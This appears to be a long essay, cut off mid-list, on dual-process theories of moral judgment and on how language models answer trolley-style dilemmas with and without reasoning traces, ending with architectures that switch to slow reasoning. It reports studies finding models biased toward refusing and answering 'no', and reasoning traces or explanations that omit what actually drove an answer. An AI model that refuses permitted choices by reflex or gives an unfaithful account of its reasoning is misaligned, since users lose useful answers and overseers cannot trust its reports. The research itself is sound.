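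The two studies are also hard to compare because their healthy groups differed from each other about as much as either patient group differed from its own controls. McCormick and colleagues report that the prefrontal patients approved of 70.5% of high-conflict sacrifices, about twice the rate of the hippocampal patients in their own study. But the healthy participants in their study approved of 65.0%, almost as many as the prefrontal patients. The odds ratio implies that the healthy participants in the prefrontal study approved of roughly a third, much like the hippocampal patients. Comparisons within each study are safer but still rough, because each study had only five or six patients.

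The scenarios are also imperfect. According to Quinlan and Cohen, five professional philosophers reviewed this set and found that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

The patient studies are reasonable evidence that different parts of the brain contribute different things to a verdict. They don't by themselves show that the brain contains two processes, each with its own answer. Damage to a car's brakes and damage to its engine have opposite effects on its speed, but the car doesn't contain two systems that each set a target speed.

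### A single noisy valuation

Quinlan and Cohen think psychologists have never really tested whether there are two processes. Inferring how a person reasoned from her answer rests on three assumptions, which they call exclusivity (there are only two kinds of reasoning), the prescriptive assumption (each kind always recommends the same choice) and infallibility (nobody makes mistakes). De Neys uses "exclusivity" differently, for the view that only deliberation can produce certain answers.

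They argue that process dissociation and the CNI model inherit these assumptions. For instance, someone who tries to choose the better outcome and gets it wrong scores as less sensitive to consequences in the CNI model.

The same criticism applies to part of the patient evidence. An experimenter who counts "yes" answers learns that prefrontal damage makes people say yes more often, but has to assume the reasoning behind those answers. The hippocampal and amygdala patients also gave reasons, which are evidence about their reasoning that doesn't depend on how anyone labels their answers. Quinlan and Cohen discuss only the prefrontal patients. They point out that the damage included an area that Greene had linked to utilitarian control, so his theory might have predicted fewer utilitarian answers. Greene replied that the loss of emotional reactions left nothing to control. Quinlan and Cohen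 regard this as one of several explanations that he came up with only after seeing the data.

Their alternative is psychological value theory, which Cohen and his collaborators developed. According to this theory, people facing a dilemma try to save whatever they value more, as they would in any other choice. Their sense of each option's value fluctuates, so they sometimes choose the one they usually value less.

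Suppose a woman values five strangers at 10 on average and one stranger at 6, and each value varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 3. The difference averages 4, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. If she compared them once, she would favour the five about 83% of the time and the one about 17% of the time. An experimenter might attribute these answers to two kinds of reasoning, although the same process produced both.

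In the full theory, she makes many such comparisons and answers when one side is far enough ahead, much as in the sequential sampling models that other critics have offered De Neys. In the footbridge case, unlike the lever case, she starts out biased towards doing nothing, so she needs more evidence before she pushes. Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variance in choices and response times across several experiments. The fit is impressive, though they developed the theory themselves. Calling the aversion to pushing a "bias" also doesn't explain where it comes from, which is what Greene and Cushman are trying to do.

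### What would tell the accounts apart

Quinlan and Cohen suspect that there is no pattern of data that every dual-process theorist would accept as a refutation. Their own article is some evidence against this, since it lists failed predictions about response times and cognitive load, and Greene gave up the claim about speed because of such failures. But the parts of the theory he has kept are harder to test. The criticism would be much weaker if he or Cushman specified in advance how the two kinds of valuation combine.

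Varying the number of lives at stake and the manner of the killing separately would be more informative than comparing overall rates of approval, because both accounts can explain a rise or a fall in approval. If the two answers have distinct sources, prefrontal patients should still respond to the number of lives but care less than other people about whether the killing involves a push. Amygdala patients should show the reverse. If damage only changes a bias towards or away from action, both groups should respond to both factors, with approval higher or lower throughout. The amygdala patients in the existing study refused almost every sacrifice, so researchers would need dilemmas in which these patients sometimes accept one.

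Response times could also help. In sequential sampling models, a bias in the starting point affects the fastest answers most and fades among the slowest, because by then the accumulated evidence has outweighed it. A change in how much someone values an outcome affects fast and slow answers alike. The second pattern would rule out a pure starting bias, but a single process with altered values could still produce it.

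A more direct test would look for stored values in a case where no bad outcome could explain the reaction. Experimenters could tell participants that the figure on the footbridge is a dummy, then ask them to push it off. If participants hesitate more than they would before pulling a lever that drops the same dummy, then something about pushing bothers them apart from its consequences. A theory that people compare only the value of what would be saved does not obviously predict this extra hesitation.

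### Automatic settings and manual mode

Greene also uses his comparison of the moral brain to a camera to argue about which answers to trust. He thinks that automatic moral reactions are good guides to familiar situations, because evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them, just as a camera's presets suit the scenes its makers had in mind. Problems such as climate change and global poverty call for deliberation, the camera's manual mode, because neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has had a chance to shape our automatic reactions to them.

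Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set the argument out in steps, which in brief are:

1. On unfamiliar problems, we ought to trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional reactions produce deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning produces utilitarian ones.
4. So on unfamiliar moral problems, we ought to trust utilitarian judgments more than deontological ones.

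The philosopher R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple learned principles, such as keeping promises and not killing, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they examine which principles to have and what to do when principles conflict. Hare believed that critical thinking, done properly, is utilitarian. He also thought that people should mostly stay at the intuitive level, because they are short of time and information and good at making excuses for themselves. Hare reached this view by philosophical argument, so it doesn't depend on how people's brains respond to trolley problems.

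Greene's argument does depend on psychology, and Dale and Gawronski dispute its third step. In experiments with the CNI model, making participants more personally involved in a dilemma increased their general preference for inaction but reduced their sensitivity to norms. If emotion made people follow norms, that sensitivity should have increased. In another experiment, putting people in a happy mood reduced their sensitivity to norms without changing their preference for inaction. Greene could explain the first result by saying that emotion works through the preference for inaction, but this would conflict with the explanation he needs for the second. The challenge is fair if the CNI model's measures are sound, which Baron and Goodwin doubt.

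The third step also looks too broad. Dale and Gawronski mention the philosopher Richard Dean's examples of keeping a promise, not shoplifting and praying at set times. People can follow such rules without any alarm going off.

### Whether facts about processing can rank moral theories

Even if the third step were true, someone could still reject the first. De Neys objects to treating deliberate answers as correct by definition, a mistake known as the "good System 2" fallacy. The two-response experiments on reasoning problems are one reason to reject this assumption, since most of the correct answers in them did not depend on deliberation.

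The same can happen with moral questions. In one scenario from the patient studies, someone finds a wallet containing several hundred pounds and a rich person's driving licence. A man short of money might at first feel that he has to return it all. After deliberating for a few minutes, he might decide to keep the cash, reasoning that the owner won't miss it, that he needs it more, and that anyone else would have taken it. Most people would say that his first answer was better.

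Many philosophers make the more basic objection that facts about how people reach a judgment cannot show which moral theory is true. Greene argues that people's verdicts depend on whether the killer uses personal force, which is a psychological finding. He also argues that personal force is morally irrelevant, which is a moral claim that no experiment established. Selim Berker argued in 2009 that Greene's argument depends mainly on this moral claim. Someone who accepts it already has a reason to distrust verdicts that depend on personal force, whichever part of the brain produces them.

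Greene's best reply is to agree that he needs a moral premise and to choose one his opponents share. A teacher who believes that handwriting shouldn't affect marks, but learns that she marks neat essays higher, has reason to check her marking. She has learned something about her own judgments that she couldn't have found out by rereading the essays, though she hasn't learned what makes an essay good. Similarly, most people who refuse to push would agree that using one's hands makes no moral difference in itself, and experiments can show that it affects their verdicts.

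This reply works, but it doesn't establish utilitarianism. If personal force is irrelevant and people still judge the two trolley cases differently, they are wrong about at least one of them. They could be too reluctant to push the man or too willing to pull the lever. Greene raises both possibilities, and he needs the argument about unfamiliar problems to decide between them.

The distinction between model-free and model-based valuation gives him a better version of that argument, one that does not require utilitarian answers to be slow. A stored value reflects the situations that produced it, so it cannot account for what is new about this one, whereas a model can. That is a good reason to check a strong reaction against a description of what would actually happen, but a weaker reason to trust the model over the reaction when the two disagree. An unfamiliar problem may make the model wrong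 too, and someone who estimates the effects of a climate policy over a century could easily make mistakes. A stored aversion to killing may also reflect things that a quick model leaves out, such as how often people are wrong when they think that killing someone will save others.

It isn't obvious which problems count as unfamiliar, either. Hardly anyone has had to stop a trolley with a man's body, but people have a lot of experience with killing and with the excuses others make for it. The footbridge case therefore calls for manual mode if it is described as stopping a trolley with a man's body, but it may not if it is described as a killing that someone wants to excuse.

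Finally, someone can argue for modelling the outcomes without believing that only outcomes matter. A deontologist can work out what would happen if she pushed the man, and still decide that she has no right to use him that way.

### Utilitarian, reliable or owed

Much of this dispute runs together three claims about deliberation, and a person can accept any of them without the others.

The claim that deliberation is utilitarian is about what people conclude when they think longer, so experiments can test it. In Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis, deliberation had almost no effect on verdicts on average. If that is right, arguing for more deliberation does not, in practice, amount to arguing for more utilitarian verdicts, whatever Greene or Hare would conclude from careful thought.

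Deliberation is more reliable than intuition if it tends to bring people closer to the right answer. There is no agreed standard for the right answer in the trolley cases, but partial tests are possible. Nearly everyone agrees that a verdict shouldn't depend on the order in which the cases appear, so deliberation should at least reduce order effects. It did not do so among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. Deliberation may do better when people have a fact wrong or have overlooked someone the decision affects.

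The claim that we owe people deliberation in hard cases doesn't depend on which answer it produces. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, and the doctor in charge picks a patient on a hunch. A careful committee might well have made the same choice. The other patient's family could still complain that she never gave his case proper thought and has no reasons they could examine or dispute. Both a utilitarian and a Kantian could agree with them.

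People may owe others deliberation even when it does nothing to improve decisions. The family's complaint suggests that those who suffer from a decision have a claim to reasons as well as to a good result. But if the doctor thought up her reasons after choosing, she gave the family an explanation without having deliberated. And when delay is deadly, as it is in the footbridge case, the people on the track have a stronger claim to a quick decision than to a well-considered one.

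The duty also has to be limited to hard cases. A parent who needs to think about whether to abandon her baby for her own convenience has already gone wrong, even if she ends up keeping it. People then have to rely on their own sense of which cases are hard. Someone who feels no conflict about a question will not think she has a duty to deliberate about it, and she may be the person who most needs to.

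## Moral conflict and longer reasoning in language models

People have to rely on their own sense of conflict to tell which moral questions are hard. Many now bring moral questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most recent models can answer either immediately or after writing out some reasoning, so researchers can study the same two questions in models that psychologists study in people: whether a quick answer shows any sign that the question is contested, and whether longer reasoning changes the answer.

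A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A quick answer to the footbridge case can be a single token, "yes" or "no". In a reasoning mode, the model first produces a passage of working, called a reasoning trace, that can run to thousands of tokens. It then answers with the trace as part of its input.

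### Probabilities and repeated answers

The most obvious sign of a contested question is how a model divides its probability between the answers. If "yes" gets a probability of p and "no" gets the rest, the entropy of the answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.72 when p is 0.8, and 0.08 when p is 0.99.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, compared models on contested and uncontested scenarios. In one contested scenario, reprinted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. In an uncontested one, a lifeguard sees someone struggling in the water and can swim out or ignore them. Most models had high entropy on the contested scenarios and gave the commonsense answer to the others. But some small models, such as OpenAI's text-ada-001, were also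 uncertain about the uncontested ones, apparently because they failed to follow the instructions. High entropy can therefore come from confusion as well as from two closely balanced considerations. The models all date from 2023 or earlier.

Low entropy can also mislead. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat assigned at least 99.8% probability to one answer about a coin flip, when the two outcomes should have had 50% each. A model that assigns "no" a 99% probability in the footbridge case may likewise have learned to put nearly all its probability on one answer, whatever the question.

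Researchers who cannot see a model's answer probabilities can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers differ. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 2,939 scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. It tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3. When a model's answers to a scenario varied, its verdict was also more likely to change after the researchers altered that scenario. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so repeating a question can help identify fragile verdicts but would miss many.

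A model can answer a contested moral question the same way every time. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models available by April 2026, three times in each mode. The models' quick answers differed from one another on 21 scenarios, yet no model's verdict varied across the three runs on more than 7. This is partly because Madur ran three of the models at a temperature of zero, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. At that setting, a model with a 51% probability of refusing would refuse on nearly every run.

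### What models report

Models can also state how confident they are. In the sample answers that Madur reprints, all five models approve of pulling the lever, with an average confidence of 4.4 out of 5. On the footbridge case, Gemini 3 Flash approves of pushing and the other four refuse, but average confidence is still 4.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher confidence rating for refusing to push (4) than for pulling the lever (3). Five answers per case are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that stated confidence tracks disagreement among the models.

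It isn't always clear what a model's stated confidence refers to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records trolley answers in which this small model from 2024 wrote that there is no one right answer, chose neither option, and gave its confidence as 8. The model may have been confident that the question has no single answer, or it may have given a number because the prompt called for one.

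People who feel torn sometimes decline to choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people asked which patient should receive a kidney often declined to pick one when the considerations were closely balanced. Models available by mid-2025 almost always picked a patient, even when the researchers let them decline.

A model's failure to mention a conflict is weak evidence that it failed to detect it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with two incompatible instructions about which persona to adopt, a conflict unrelated to morality. Models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the instructions were compatible, but only 22% of the time when simply carrying out a task. Asking directly may lead models to report a conflict, however, so the 72% needs to be compared with how often the same models report a conflict between compatible instructions.

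### Signals inside the network

Researchers can look for conflict in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from those numbers.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on deontological examples and another on utilitarian ones. They then looked for scenarios on which the probes confidently disagreed:

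C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and each probe's confidence c is 2|p − 0.5|. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, both confidences are 0.8 and C is 0.64. If they are 0.1 and 0.55, the second probe's confidence is only 0.1 and C falls to 0.045. Like the measure that Botvinick and colleagues proposed for the anterior cingulate, C is high only when both sides are strong.

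Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers per scenario and found that the answers varied more when C was high. This pattern appeared in models from different families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. This is probably the closest anyone has come to finding a conflict signal for moral questions, but it has serious weaknesses. Harder scenarios could increase both C and the variation. Later checks showed that the probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. The probes also stayed confident when they failed on scenarios from another ethical framework, so a high C may reflect an error in one probe rather than two competing answers in the network.

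*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines moral conflict in two small models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE. The researchers trained probes for six moral values, such as care and loyalty, and examined dilemmas in which two of the values clash. The directions for the two values accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's representation. The researchers attribute the other 88% to structure specific to the conflict. That seems premature, because the activations also have to represent the dilemma's characters, setting and length.

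Neither study has a matched control. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) has one, although its items concern conflicting information rather than morality. The researchers wrote a conflicting and a consistent version of each item and tested whether a classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish them. In the middle and later layers, the area under the curve exceeded 0.85 for most types of conflict, meaning that the classifier gave a randomly chosen conflicting item a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one more than 85% of the time.

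### A matched test for moral dilemmas

No published experiment seems to have run such a test on language models with moral dilemmas, as Białek and De Neys did with people. Scherrer and colleagues compared contested scenarios with uncontested ones, but scenarios such as helping a dying mother and rescuing a swimmer differ in far more than whether reasons conflict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that most focused on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Such evaluations reveal little about whether a model that gave the expected answer detected the case against it.

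A good test would also have to vary the wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses changed when they merely relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

In four studies published in 2025, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found larger problems. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Counting their refusals to act as deontological would therefore be a mistake of the kind the CNI model is designed to prevent.

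The models also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reversed the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a model that might answer "no" both to leaving a call to help a roommate and to staying on the call rather than helping. On everyday dilemmas, reversing the question made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

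Memorization is another problem. Philosophers have written about trolley problems for half a century, and their texts are almost certainly in the training data. A model may therefore repeat the usual human judgment, that pulling the lever is acceptable but pushing someone is not, without reasoning about the dilemma. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) offers one remedy by generating new dilemmas from templates. Changing only the names and the vehicle would not be enough, because a model could still match the dilemma to the trolley problem.

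An experiment that dealt with these problems could go like this:

1. Researchers write new sacrificial dilemmas, each with a no-conflict version that swaps the numbers. They mention the smaller group first in half the stories, so that the order of the numbers does not give the version away.
2. They put both versions to a model with its reasoning mode off, in several wordings. "Yes" means acting in half of them and not acting in the rest.
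3. They select the stories in which the model refuses both times, and compare the probabilities, the spread of repeated answers and the stated confidence.
4. If they have access to the network's activations, they train a probe to distinguish the versions on some stories and test it on others.
5. They repeat all this with stories in which the numbers change but nobody comes to harm. A probe that works equally well on those is probably detecting the numbers, not a moral conflict.

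Conflict can be present even when a model's answers are far from evenly split, since it lowered people's confidence only slightly in the experiments by Białek and De Neys. The equivalent in a model might be a fall in the probability of refusing from 99.9% to 99%. Researchers should compare odds, because this small change in probability is a roughly tenfold fall in the odds, from 999:1 to 99:1.

### The same model with and without a trace

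To find out whether longer reasoning changes moral answers, researchers should ideally compare a model with itself, because two different models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. Madur did this by switching each provider's reasoning mode on and off. The scenarios included 15 trolley-style problems. Each model gave a verdict and also named the ethical framework behind it, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological". The table shows how often its usual answer changed between the two modes:

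| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed between modes, and some of those changes may be noise, because verdicts sometimes varied between runs in the same mode. This was also a rather weak test of long reasoning, because Claude's traces averaged 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, and Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. Madur counted the changed verdicts without sorting them by direction. The small shifts in framework labels were not statistically reliable for any model.

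Reasoning brought the models somewhat closer together on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. Among the five models, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur warns that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. These scenarios were also selected because the models had disagreed in instant mode, so some of the disagreement would probably have disappeared on any second measurement. On four other scenarios, three of them trolley problems, the models had been unanimous in instant mode, but one model in each case disagreed after reasoning.

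Madur's most encouraging result concerns irrelevant details. The benchmark includes ten cases that each come in three versions, with people of different backgrounds. With reasoning on, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on one case instead of three, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on one instead of two. If this held up in a larger set, it would be evidence that reasoning can make moral answers more reliable without making them more utilitarian. (Some of the details aren't clearly irrelevant, however. In one case, a parent steals either because the children have not eaten for two days or because he or she would rather not pay.)

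An earlier claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian came from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. In 2025, they reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini approved of more sacrifices than GPT-4o, which does not produce a reasoning trace before answering. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and varied the wording. The original prompt named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?", while another described the situation in full. Each percentage in the table is the share of 100 answers that approved of the sacrifice:

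| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's 14% approval rate on the lever case came mostly from refusals and evasive replies, which disappeared when Himmelreich described the case. All four models then approved almost every time, so reasoning made no visible difference. On the described footbridge case, however, the two reasoning models approved far more often than the others. This looks like what the corrective model predicts for people, but it depends on the wording. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini approved 92% of the time, more than o3-mini's 53%. The four models also had different training, so the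 footbridge result cannot isolate the effect of the trace. GPT-4o's approval rate on the lever case also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, even though the prompt was identical.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested many models from 2024 and early 2025 on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save (*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, 2025). The prompts told models either to reason before deciding or to decide first and explain afterwards. The researchers scored choices between groups of unequal size from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The average score was 0.64 when models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

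That is a substantial shift towards saving more lives, but not clearly towards accepting sacrifices. The car will hit one group or the other, and a deontologist could easily choose to save the larger group because doing so doesn't require using anyone as a means. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide before reasoning may rely on associations with details such as age or occupation, while models that reason first consider how many people are in each group.

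Six reasoning models scored 0.13 higher on average than their closest ordinary counterparts, which reasoned step by step before deciding. But only the two Qwen 3 pairs used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. Their scores rose by just 0.02 and 0.05, though they had little room to rise because they started at 0.92 and 0.95. The largest increases, 0.25 and 0.29, were in Llama models that DeepSeek had retrained to reason, so the retraining may have changed the answers as much as the reasoning trace did.

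Discussion between models also adds reasoning before a verdict, and it doesn't consistently shift judgments in one direction either. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), discussion made GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 less utilitarian in dilemmas about failing to act, but made a Qwen model more utilitarian.

Together, the studies give little support to the idea that reasoning generally makes models utilitarian. Reasoning seems to help models choose the larger of two groups. In the footbridge case, some reasoning models approve more often than their predecessors, but the models Madur tested mostly gave the same verdicts with reasoning switched on. None of these studies separates sensitivity to consequences and norms from a preference for inaction, so a model could also have become more willing to act without giving more weight to the number of people affected.

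### What the written trace reveals

A model may settle on its answer before its reasoning trace begins, so the trace may not show how it reached that answer. Samway and colleagues found that the reasons models gave before deciding predicted their choices better than the reasons they gave afterwards, which they take as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful. This is only a correlation across models, though, and they cite other work showing that models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

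Madur's results give a more recent reason for doubt. In all five models, the framework label changed more often than the verdict. Claude's label changed on 9% of scenarios and its verdict on 1%. If the named framework had determined the verdict, more verdicts might have changed with it, although utilitarians and deontologists agree about many cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) similarly reports that models' choices in six dilemmas depended mainly on the dilemma and hardly at all on how sophisticated their stated moral reasoning was. This doesn't prove the reasoning was insincere, because the same principle can support breaking a promise in one case and obeying a rule in another.

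A trace can also contain things the final answer omits. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models information that contradicted what they had learned in training. Gemini and two open-weight models flagged the contradiction considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. The questions were factual, but an answer to a moral question could leave out a conflict in the same way. Users may not be able to check, since some providers show only a summary of the trace.

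To find out what a reasoning trace does, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes close to this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3, which sometimes choose actions that they call wrong when asked to judge them. Reasoning about what was at stake moved their choices towards their own judgments. Restating the situation at similar length, without evaluating it, did less, so the trace's content mattered as well as its length. In OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, so some of the benefit may have come from being reminded of the norm. OLMo-3 also finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs, so its result mostly concerns unfinished reasoning.

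Another method is to add a remark to the prompt that should not affect a moral choice, such as what most people prefer, and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) sorts each consideration in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces by whether the model mentioned it and whether it acted on it. If the added remark changes the answer but never appears in the trace, the trace omits part of the cause.

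### Where the comparison with people fails

The same network, with the same weights, produces both a model's quick answer and its reasoning trace, so the two may not correspond to intuition and deliberation. A longer trace means running that network more times on a growing text. Nobody has established an equivalent of cognitive load for language models. Switching off the reasoning mode removes the written steps but leaves all the computation that goes into each token.

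Model refusals can also come from sources that have no clear human counterpart. In the last study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, Llama 3.1 showed strong biases towards inaction and "no" after its developers had trained it to be a chatbot, but not before. The chatbot's refusals seem to reflect what developers and users consider good behaviour in a chatbot, though someone who saw only the refusals might attribute them to something like Greene's alarm bell.

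*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares model decisions on 100 dilemmas with people's quick and considered votes. The models agreed with the quick votes between 62% and 88% of the time, and with the considered votes about as often. If models' answers were like human intuitions, they might match the quick votes more closely. But the comparison can show this only if people's two votes often differ, and in the two-response experiments people mostly kept their first answer.

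A model's quick answer may also reflect deliberation it learned from in training. Models learn from books and articles by people who spent years thinking about trolley cases, and developers often train them further on worked-out reasoning. In Madur's study, four of the five models refused to push the man when they answered without a reasoning trace. In the answers that Madur reprints, all four object to using him as a means, which is an application of Kant's rule rather than a gut reaction. If such a model gives the same verdict after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the trace may have added nothing because the quick answer already reflected the same arguments.

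## Building a switch for moral questions into AI systems

Longer reasoning takes more time and money, and on moral questions it often leaves a model's answer unchanged. Developers therefore have good reason to save it for cases where it might help, but they need a way to recognise those cases. Several systems can already do this, though most were designed for other kinds of problems.

### SOFAI

Researchers at IBM and several universities based SOFAI (short for "slow and fast AI") on Daniel Kahneman's popular account of System 1 and System 2. In an early paper on the idea, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) suggested that a machine might switch to slow thinking when the fast system finds no solution, when a mistake could be dangerous, or when someone needs an explanation. It might also switch when the fast system offers two diverging policies and getting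 the answer right is important. They gave moral judgment as an example of competing priorities, and left open whether ethical theories such as deontology belong to either system.

The idea of diverging policies is close to De Neys's conflict trigger, but the version that followed used a simpler one. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, a later paper with the same main title, describe how it works:

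1. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience and reports its confidence.
2. A metacognitive module, which monitors the solvers, makes a rough check. It accepts the fast answer if time or memory is short, or if confidence is high enough for the reward at stake.
3. Otherwise the module makes a more careful check. From records of the same task, it estimates how much better a slow solver would do and what running it would cost.
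4. If the expected improvement exceeds the cost, the slow solver runs. If not, the fast answer stands.

In the careful check, the module multiplies the fast answer's expected reward by the fast solver's confidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the expected reward is 10 and the confidence is 0.6, so the fast answer is worth 6. If the slow solver's expected reward is 9 and running it uses resources worth 2, the improvement of 3 justifies running it. With a confidence of 0.8, the fast answer would be worth 8, and the improvement of 1 would be too small to justify running the slow solver. This calculation is a simple version of the expected value of control.

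SOFAI is serial by design, since the slow solver starts only when the module calls it. But its designers do not assume that the slow answer is always better.

Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, tested SOFAI on routes across nine-by-nine grids. Each move lost 4 points, and breaking a constraint, such as entering a forbidden square, lost 50. The module made its careful check if the system had little experience of a square, was doing worse than usual, or had confidence of 0.4 or less. Over 10 grids and 1,000 routes, the combined system scored higher and took less time than either solver alone. It mostly used the slow solver at first, but after about 450 routes it used the fast one more often, because the fast solver could draw on the slow one's good moves. People similarly turn deliberate procedures into intuitions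 through practice.

The experiment is a weaker test of weighing benefits against costs, because the researchers set the required improvement per unit of cost to zero, so any expected improvement was enough to call the slow solver if there was time to run it. The group's later journal article, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, also tests the architecture on navigation.

On a grid, the system learns how many points each move earned and uses them to estimate its confidence and the benefit of the slow solver. Moral advice, such as whether to report a friend to the police, does not come with a score. The grid version also has only one fast solver, so it cannot have the diverging policies that Booch and colleagues had in mind.

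### Checking the answer itself

Later versions of SOFAI check the fast answer directly. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes a version in which a language model gets feedback on its mistakes and tries again. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for graph colouring and for fixing bugs in code.

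In graph colouring, the model has to colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. A program calculates the share of connections that satisfy this rule. If the share is too low, the program sends the model a description of its errors. After a fixed number of attempts, or when the answers stop improving, a slower reasoning model takes over. With up to 15 attempts, the small model Granite 3.3 solved more problems than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 8B did alone, and the biggest gain came within the first five attempts.

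A program can easily check a graph colouring, even when finding one is hard, but no program can check whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge. A program could check parts of a moral answer, such as whether the model counted the people correctly or gave the same verdict when they appeared in a different order, but an answer can pass those tests and still be wrong.

### Routers in commercial models

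OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and advertised it as a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the system had a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router. The router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

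Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained about worse performance and that many people blamed the router. They had expected a single model but got a network of stronger and weaker ones.

Complexity is a doubtful trigger for deliberation on moral questions. "Should I read my daughter's diary?" is a short question that needs no tools, but a parent could reasonably think about it for a week. Explicit requests for deliberation are more useful, although they depend on the user already suspecting that the question is hard.

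OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, how often people preferred its responses, and when users switched models. Most moral questions have no agreed measure of correctness, so the other two signals would presumably count for more. If users prefer quick answers that agree with them, the router could learn to treat the diary question as needing little thought.

OpenAI planned to combine the two models into one. Without a separate router, training would determine what triggers longer reasoning, and outsiders could study the trigger only by varying the questions. Madur's results show that models differ greatly in how much they reason about moral questions. It would be more useful to test whether each model reasons longer about a dilemma than about a version without the conflict.

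### A switch that plays Doom

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested switching in the video game Doom, where the game carries on while the slow model thinks. A small, fast model chose a command every half second. A reasoning model took over for a while when any of five things happened:

- The fast model's top probability stayed below a threshold for three decisions in a row.
- The player hardly moved for five seconds with no enemy in sight.
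- The game could not carry out three of the last six commands.
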